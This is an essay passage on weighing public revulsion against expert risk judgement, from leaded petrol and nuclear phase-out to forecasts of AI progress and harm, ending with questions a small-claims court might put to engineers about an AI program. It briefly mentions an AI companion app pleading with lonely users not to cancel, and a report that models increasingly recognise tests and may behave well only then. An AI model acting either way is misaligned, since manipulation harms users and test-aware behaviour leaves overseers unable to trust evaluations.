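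Leaded petrol fits the bottom left box less well, because it alarmed the public at first. In October 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive, some of them after violent delusions. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", and several American cities and states banned it. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee of experts investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed, and public concern mostly faded for about 40 years. Meanwhile, exhaust fumes exposed children around the world to lead, which damages the developing brain. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

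So the experts calmed a fear that proved justified, although people in 1924 mainly feared sudden madness and death, which the workers' exposure had caused but ordinary exhaust didn't. Exhaust instead caused a small loss of intelligence in millions of children, which no parent could have noticed in her own child.

### Treatments that experts approved

Lobotomy and eugenic sterilisation were also missed hazards, but specialists themselves promoted them. In a lobotomy, a surgeon cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes to relieve mental illness. António Egas Moniz, who introduced the operation, shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine for it. American doctors carried out tens of thousands of lobotomies. Some patients died, and many others lost much of their initiative and personality.

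More than 30 American states passed laws in the twentieth century that allowed officials to sterilise people they considered unfit to have children, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under these laws. Many prominent biologists and physicians supported the policy, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 by eight votes to one.

In a 1937 survey by *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives", so most ordinary people did not know better than the experts. Neither expert opinion nor a poll of the whole population gave a small and despised group much protection. The people facing the operation were best placed to object, but officials rarely gave their objections any weight.

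The Catholic Church objected to both eugenic sterilisation and IVF. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and in 1978 a spokesman for the American bishops said of IVF that the scientific ability to alter conception didn't confer a moral right to do so. Both objections came from a similar view of human reproduction. Judged by harm to the people involved, the church was right about sterilisation and mostly wrong about IVF, though a Catholic could reply that harm isn't the only test.

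### Revulsion that proved right

Poison gas is a poor test of moral reactions because people could predict that a weapon would kill without any special moral sense. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Armies used gas anyway in the First World War and killed roughly 90,000 people with it, so the delegates' revulsion was well founded.

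Fear of fallout from nuclear weapons tests looks like a more promising example of people recoiling at an idea and later proving right, but much of the protest was a response to evidence of harm. Protests grew during the 1950s, often after evidence of contamination, some of it from scientists who opposed the tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from tests in Nevada could have caused tens of thousands of thyroid cancers.

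A good test case would be a practice that its promoters sincerely thought beneficial, that people found repugnant before there was evidence of harm, and that then did the kind of harm they feared. Eugenic sterilisation, which Catholics opposed, comes closest of these three cases, although the opposition came from a minority with a developed doctrine. Such well-known examples can't show how often revulsion has proved justified.

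### The 88 alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume on early warnings. Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which someone had made this complaint, and found 88. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

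- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%.

For the evidence, they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, and then to research journals. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

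| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | A link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
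| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were swine flu, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude from these results that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms shouldn't prevent justified precautions.

The review says little about public disgust, because it is about regulators' decisions. In January 1976, twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. Leading scientists advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before the government suspended the programme. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. Experts raised this false alarm, and public disgust played no part in it. The same is true of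 corn blight, a crop disease that the US Department of Agriculture wrongly expected to return on a large scale, and largely of saccharin, where the warning came from bladder cancer in rats. Only food irradiation involved much public distaste for a technology.

The first condition leaves out cases like the MMR scare. In 1998, a small study suggested that the vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no such link, but many British parents had already refused to vaccinate their children. For anyone studying public reactions, this is a clear false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This makes sense for their study, since they were asking whether precaution leads to overregulation.

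Four out of 88 isn't the false-alarm rate either, because more than a third of the cases were unresolved. Of the 32 alarms with a clear verdict on the original risk, 4 were false, or one in eight. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were also baseless, the share would be 15 out of 43, or about a third. But at least one of those 11 was justified, since it concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

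Hansen and Tickner also required high confidence that a risk didn't exist before calling an alarm false. To call it real, they needed only a hazard and some exposure to it, even if the harm was smaller than people had feared. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests. A list of exaggerated alarms would therefore be longer than a list of completely false ones.

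The comparison with missed hazards has a further weakness. The European Environment Agency's first volume examined 14 hazards for which, as Hansen and Tickner say, early warnings existed but nobody acted on them. Its editors chose the hazards for that reason, so the volume can't be used to estimate how common missed hazards are.

### Nuclear power and its alternatives

In the 1979 study of lay judgements, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies. Nuclear power has had two very serious accidents since then, but it has killed far fewer people than the fuels it could replace. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

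| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is the assumed number of deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 (433) and the Fukushima accident of 2011 (2,314), divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants produced from 1965 to 2021.

The Chernobyl number is the most disputed. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts the confirmed deaths below 100 and the likely total at 300 to 500. Other estimates run from 4,000 to as many as 60,000. These estimates assume that even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer, so small risks to millions of people add up to many deaths. United Nations scientists have since said they don't expect health effects in the general population. Even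 if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, nuclear power's death rate would be 0.64 per terawatt-hour, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. To match coal's death rate, nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people by 2021.

Of the 2,314 deaths at Fukushima, the Japanese government attributes one to radiation. The other 2,313 resulted from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, though they are hard to separate from the effects of the earthquake and tsunami. Evacuation therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the deaths counted in the nuclear figure. Nobody knows how many people would have died if residents had stayed.

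The fossil fuel figures are old and probably too low. According to the source note to Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026), they come from a 2007 paper on European power plants, which have good pollution controls. Worldwide, the true rates could be four to nine times higher. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small and uncertain to matter.

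Past deaths can't rule out a worse accident in future, and many of the people who ranked nuclear power first were thinking of such an accident. A single event can greatly change a technology's death rate. Hydropower's would be 0.04 without the 1975 failure of the Banqiao Dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. Yet dams have never inspired nearly as much fear as reactors.

Hansen and Tickner don't accept that fear of nuclear power was a false alarm. They point to radioactive waste and high costs as well as accidents, and note that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident. So public fear was only one reason the American industry stalled. But high costs are a reason to choose another power source, not evidence that reactors are dangerous. Nuclear power would also fit at least as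 well among the cases where reducing one risk increases another, since a country that gives up reactors needs another source of electricity, which has its own risks.

In Germany, for example, people had protested against nuclear plants since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. A government that included the Green Party agreed to close all the reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the closures, but after Fukushima some 250,000 people protested and the government reversed that decision. Eight of the 17 reactors closed in 2011, and the last three closed in 2023.

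In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effects of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, renewable output and other conditions, then used it to predict what each German power plant would produce with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

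This first version, a working paper, put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the paper's estimate of the deaths. At that rate, two and a half years of the phase-out would have killed as many people as Our World in Data attributes to Chernobyl and Fukushima together. In the version published in a journal in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. The estimate of 1,100 deaths a year is therefore probably too high, but the phase-out still looks deadly.

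If a severe accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, the reduced risk of one was worth about a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the decision cost. The world's power reactors have had two accidents of the highest severity in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year), or about one in 10,000. At that rate, closing ten reactors would prevent such an accident about once in 1,000 years, which is worth €0.3 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to justify the decision. Someone could still defend it if they thought that German reactors were ten times as dangerous as the world average or that an accident would cost €3 trillion, or if they cared a great deal about leaving no more waste to later generations.

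A defender of the phase-out could also say that coal caused the deaths, and that Germany should have closed its coal plants too. Perhaps it should have, but if the reactors had kept running, its rapidly growing wind and solar power could have replaced coal. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports filled most of the gap left by the reactors through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

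Even so, 81% of Germans favoured the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The argument continues, and Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (November 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new direction in German energy policy, with nuclear power as part of the solution.

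### What the four boxes leave out

Vaccination, IVF and asbestos are in the table because they make good stories, so people remember them. A false alarm makes a good story if the technology later saves millions of lives, as does a missed hazard if it kills thousands. Hardly anyone writes about a technology that a few people found creepy and that then had little effect. Such technologies belong in the bottom right box, which must contain far more of them than the other three boxes contain of theirs, though almost no historians study them.

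This matters because counting only the memorable cases can make an informative reaction look worthless. Suppose there are 1,050 new technologies, of which 50 prove seriously harmful. People recoil from 10 of the 50 harmful ones and from 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Five out of every six cases of revulsion are then false alarms, and people miss 40 of the 50 hazards. A historian could find many examples of either mistake, but a technology that people recoil from still has a 1 in 6 chance of being harmful, compared with about 1 in 21 for technologies in general. These numbers are invented, and revulsion could be a better or worse guide in reality.

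A second distortion comes from technologies that revulsion stopped. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll of 1,005 adults soon after the news of Dolly the sheep, 93% said that cloning humans was a bad idea and 56% said they wouldn't eat meat from cloned animals. The reaction to cloned meat was later tested against evidence. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other. The reaction to human cloning hasn't been tested, because nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The opposition may have prevented harm to hundreds of children, or it may have kept infertile couples from having healthy ones, but neither outcome would appear in the historical record.

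Public revulsion can also look mistaken because it helped reduce the harm. In 1898, after decades of protest about vaccination, England ended the arm-to-arm method, which had sometimes spread syphilis. Anyone who judges the protesters by the safety of later vaccines is relying partly on a change the protesters helped bring about. Similarly, if angry users force an AI companion app to stop pleading with lonely people not to cancel, a study of the improved app may find little harm, and the company may cite it as proof that the anger was groundless.

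Protest can also have the opposite effect, as in Germany, where it left more people breathing coal smoke. A historian can't correct for either effect without estimating what would have happened if nobody had protested. Jarvis and colleagues could do this for German electricity because they had hourly records of the power plants, but nobody has comparable records for Victorian vaccination.

### A pattern that survives

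Missed hazards show that a lack of revulsion is poor evidence of safety, even if they aren't a random sample. Asbestos alone shows that a very large harm can provoke almost no reaction for decades, and there are several similar cases. The harm from asbestos was slow, the harm from leaded petrol was spread thinly over millions of people, and thalidomide injured children before birth, when no one could see them. An AI system that makes slightly worse decisions about millions of loans would spread harm much as leaded petrol did. Regulators should deliberately look for such harms.

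The false alarms support a similar but weaker claim, that revulsion can't establish harm by itself, because many people can feel strong revulsion at something that does great good. Vaccination, IVF and modified food all involve the body, reproduction or eating, as one would expect if disgust began as a defence against contamination. But three famous examples can't show that revulsion is less reliable in these areas than in others, especially since people may remember them because they are about bodies and babies.

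Experts have also misjudged past technologies, so their assessments aren't a safe alternative to public reactions. Specialists promoted lobotomy and sterilisation and reassured people about leaded petrol, and Britain's medical establishment recoiled from IVF. Kelsey was right about thalidomide because she insisted on data that the manufacturer hadn't supplied. A regulator can also ask a company selling an AI product for missing data, whatever the public feels about the product.

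The German case also raises the question of what people will use instead, which revulsion tends to make them overlook. If the small-claims court rejects its program, claimants may get a human judge within a month, or they may wait two years and give up. The same objection to the same program deserves a different answer in each case.

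## Testing the expert risk assessment

Specialists once promoted lobotomy, so the small-claims court shouldn't accept its engineers' estimate of the program's risk just because they know more about AI than claimants do. It should also ask how accurate such estimates usually are. Many expert forecasts about AI concern the distant future, but some short-term ones can now be compared with what happened.

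### Forecasts that now have answers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or *superforecasters*, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

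Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the third-worst of 100 participants would be. Participants had months to study the questions and argue about them, so the gap may reflect effort as well as knowledge.

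Individual experts and superforecasters still failed to beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or assuming the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. The court would therefore probably learn more from the median answer of ten engineers than from one senior engineer's.

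On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The table shows how much probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

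One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, because an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can only be judged over many forecasts. These four outcomes also depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large miss than four separate misses.

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which counts in favour of their view of AI. But they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they may simply be more optimistic about technology.

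### A proof that came early

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts about AI in regular surveys since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

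One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public's forecasts were similar. Many sceptics pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and some doubted that the current kind of AI could produce the new concepts the problems seemed to need.

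About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by one of the company's AI systems, showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

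The experts may have thought a mathematical solution was more likely than their 10% forecast suggests. Under the survey's rules, the answer is "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports a solution. Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many of the more doubtful forecasters gave this as a reason for a low number. But the wait matters much less for 2030, and the experts' forecast for that date was still only 20%.

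A more recent forecast also looks slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

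Using the public's forecasts instead wouldn't have helped much. The public expected slower progress than the experts did on most LEAP questions, and about the same progress on the prize problems.

### What experts expect AI to do to people

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

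The public was less worried than the experts here, although in general surveys it rates AI as riskier than experts do. Averaging the public's forecast with the experts' would have lowered the estimated risk. The public may expect less harm because it expects less powerful AI, or it may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to disasters of this size.

LEAP also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

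| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts cover only harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, in which forecasters considered what rapid progress could bring, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A government deciding how fast AI should develop would need both sets of forecasts.

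The 272 specialists who ranked AI risks by priority gave much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking, which came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons.

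LEAP's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a far larger death toll, or the same financial loss, from just one kind of risk.

Part of this difference comes from definitions, since LEAP's question covered a single event, while the Delphi scale also included damage to rights, privacy and democracy. The way participants were selected may explain more of it. Some Delphi participants had nominated themselves, and all of them estimated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters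 do.

### Disagreement behind the averages

The Delphi estimate of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval is for the panel's average, and many individual answers may lie well outside it. Experts mostly agreed that the typical harm would be substantial, but they differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended.

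In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the court asks one engineer for a range, even an honest range will probably leave out about half of the uncertainty. On the prize problems, for example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance of success by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

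Wording can also distort an expert survey. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the blogger titotal pointed out that the predicted share of the panel choosing "rapid" is not the probability of rapid progress.

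Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer to LEAP's question is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. On the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would mean she thinks the chance is about 16%. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned like this, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

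The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel, because it can check a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030 even if people still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. The error affects only one of the 18 questions in those surveys, but that question was the closest to what many readers wanted to know.

### Knowing what AI can do and knowing what harm it will do

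Forecasts about mathematics and software cover *capability*, meaning what an AI system can do. Harm also depends on who uses the system, what they use it for and whether anyone catches its mistakes, so an expert who predicts every test score correctly could still misjudge the harm.

Suppose the court's program decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 3 in 100 wrong, as the engineers predicted, for a total of 300 wrong verdicts. If claimants notice the mistakes and appeals correct 80% of them, 60 wrong verdicts stand. If claimants assume a computer must be right and appeals correct only 20%, 240 stand. The program's lasting harm is four times as large in the second scenario, although its error rate is the same. To predict which scenario is more likely, the engineers would need to know how people behave after losing in court.

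Underestimating a model's capability can also make a harm estimate too high or too low. A stronger model may help a criminal write better malware, but may also give patients fewer wrong doses. AI's unexpectedly early success with the prize problems is therefore no reason for the court to raise its estimate of the program's error rate.

Capability forecasts affect estimates of the largest risks, but correcting them would still leave much of the uncertainty. LEAP's figures for 2100 are a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. If we ignore the scenarios in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% increases the overall chance to 6.8%. The estimate depends at least as much on the 10% and 2% figures, and no one has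 tested either of them yet.

A good short-term record doesn't show who is right about long-term risk either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were equally accurate in the short term, so their scores don't help us choose between those estimates.

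### Experts with something to gain

An engineer whose company sells the court its program has a reason to judge the program safe. A researcher who studies AI disasters may have the opposite incentive, since public fear of disasters can make it easier to raise money. An executive may also exaggerate a product's power, and even its danger, to impress investors.

The history of leaded petrol shows how a financial interest can shape a whole field. For about 40 years, the leading American authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. Industry also paid for his laboratory. Kehoe found lead in people who lived far from factories, including Mexican villagers who ate from lead-glazed dishes, and concluded that the body naturally contains lead and copes with it. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist with no stake in petrol, argued that ordinary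 Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe may have been sincere, but few independent researchers could check his work.

Experts with an interest can be defended on the grounds that they often know the most and that an interest doesn't make a claim false. In January 2025 the chief executive of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems and would do so within 12 to 18 months. Forecasters who trusted him gave high probabilities, and others dismissed his statement as corporate talk. A competitor solved the problem, Navier–Stokes, 20 months later. His forecast was closer to the truth than that of the median expert on an independent panel.

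LEAP's data are also somewhat reassuring, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies. The experts were also forecasting AI in general, and someone can do that objectively but still judge a product too favorably when her bonus depends on its launch.

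Both expert studies disclose their funders. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the results. LEAP's funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on reducing AI risks. Neither fact is a reason to reject the findings, and both studies publish enough detail for critics to find mistakes, as they did with LEAP's question about rapid progress. The court should worry more about a supplier that reports an error rate but won't let anyone else see the test cases.

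### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

An expert may have no stake in the outcome and understand the technology well, but know too little about the place where people will use it. The standard example comes from the British sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the hills where the sheep grazed. In June the government banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. They knew that clay soils trap caesium, so plants stop taking it up. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

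The farmers couldn't have measured the caesium, but they could see other mistakes. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass, which the farmers needed for later in the year. To test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination, scientists fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would do badly in pens, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Many farmers came to distrust official statements on other subjects, including the nearby Sellafield nuclear site.

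Something similar has happened with medical AI. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported that the program could tell patients with sepsis from others fairly well. At Michigan's hospital it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it did identify, so some of its correct warnings came too late to be useful.

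Some people use Wynne's case to argue for trusting the public over scientists. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have a good reply, which is that the farmers were experts who lacked certificates. They had spent their lives with sheep on those hills, and a random sample of British adults would have known no more than the scientists did. For the court, this supports consulting clerks, advice workers and people who have filed claims, but it gives no reason to consult people with no experience of small-claims hearings. Wynne's case, like other famous cases, also can't show how often local people know better than scientists.

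Researchers can include this kind of knowledge from the start. For a study of whether AI could help people cause epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 59% of them had expertise in both. Someone who has worked in a laboratory knows which steps a novice would get wrong even with perfect written instructions.

Tests before release have another problem that local knowledge cannot fix. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave with customers.

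### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the engineers test the program on 500 cases and it gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Judges are known to get 5% wrong. With 95% confidence, the program's true error rate lies between about 1.7% and 4.9%, so the engineers can report that it makes fewer mistakes than judges. With 99% confidence, the range is about 1.4% to 5.6%, so they can't. The same data support different conclusions depending on the confidence level, and the engineers can't use their knowledge of machine learning to decide which level to require.

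Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. The American philosopher Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in 1953:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
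4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Most people would demand much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe than before approving the buckles.

Let *p* be the chance that the program is worse than the judges, *A* the harm if the court approves a bad program, and *R* the harm if it rejects a good one. Approval has the lower expected harm when *p* × *A* is less than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or when *p* is below *R* / (*A* + *R*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the court should approve the program whenever *p* is below 50%. If wrongly approving it would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, *p* must be below 10%. An engineer who only reports that the program is "safe enough" has chosen a ratio of *A* to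 *R* for the court, perhaps without noticing.

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and let whoever makes the decision choose the threshold. This is good advice for the court, which should ask for *p* and its margin of error instead of a verdict. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

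The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 by showing that scientists make many such choices before they reach a final number. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. The last count, commissioned by the paper industry, was the lowest. Pathologists risk overstating dioxin's danger if they call a doubtful spot a tumour, and understating it if they don't. The court's engineers face the same choice when they decide whether a correct but badly explained verdict counts as an error.

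The experts in the Delphi study gave probabilities, as Jeffrey advised, but the study still contains value judgements. Its severity scale puts more than a million deaths at the same level as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to being as severe as 100 million deaths. They also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Under the lower threshold, some of those risks would have counted as certain catastrophes. The scale also has no category for harm to animals.

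AI companies face the same problem when they test for the worst misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. That finding may describe a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so the companies chose to act before they had proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

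Expert findings are still not a matter of taste. Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but may never replace evidence. An engineer can properly ask for 2,000 test cases instead of 500 because a wrong verdict could make someone lose their home, but wanting poor claimants to have a cheap court doesn't justify counting an error as a success. Other people can also check how much a value judgement affects the conclusion by recalculating the result with a different threshold.

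### Questions to put to an expert

- What exactly do you expect to happen, how often and by when? "Low risk" can't prove wrong. "Fewer than 4 wrong verdicts in 100 during the first year" can.

- How have your past forecasts of harm turned out? Successful forecasts of what AI can do are a poor substitute. If the expert has no record on harm, the court can at least compare her estimate with the rate at similar courts that already use such a program.

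- What did other experts say before they heard your answer? The court needs the highest and lowest estimates as well as the middle one, and the reasons for them.

- Which steps between the program's mistake and the harm to a person have you observed, and which have you assumed? An engineer may have measured the error rate and only guessed how many people will appeal.

- Who paid for the assessment, and who else can see the data? A supplier that can't publish claimants' files could still let an independent assessor test the program on them in private.

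- Who from the place of use has checked your assumptions? For the small-claims program, this should include a clerk and some people who lost their cases, since they have the most reason to notice what the forms leave out.

- What result would have led you to call the program unsafe? The expert should ideally have written this down before the tests. If she can't name such a result, she may have been looking only for confirmation.

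- Which harms did you leave out, and which did you treat as equally bad? Claimants may disagree with her about whether a month's delay is as bad as a small error in the sum awarded.

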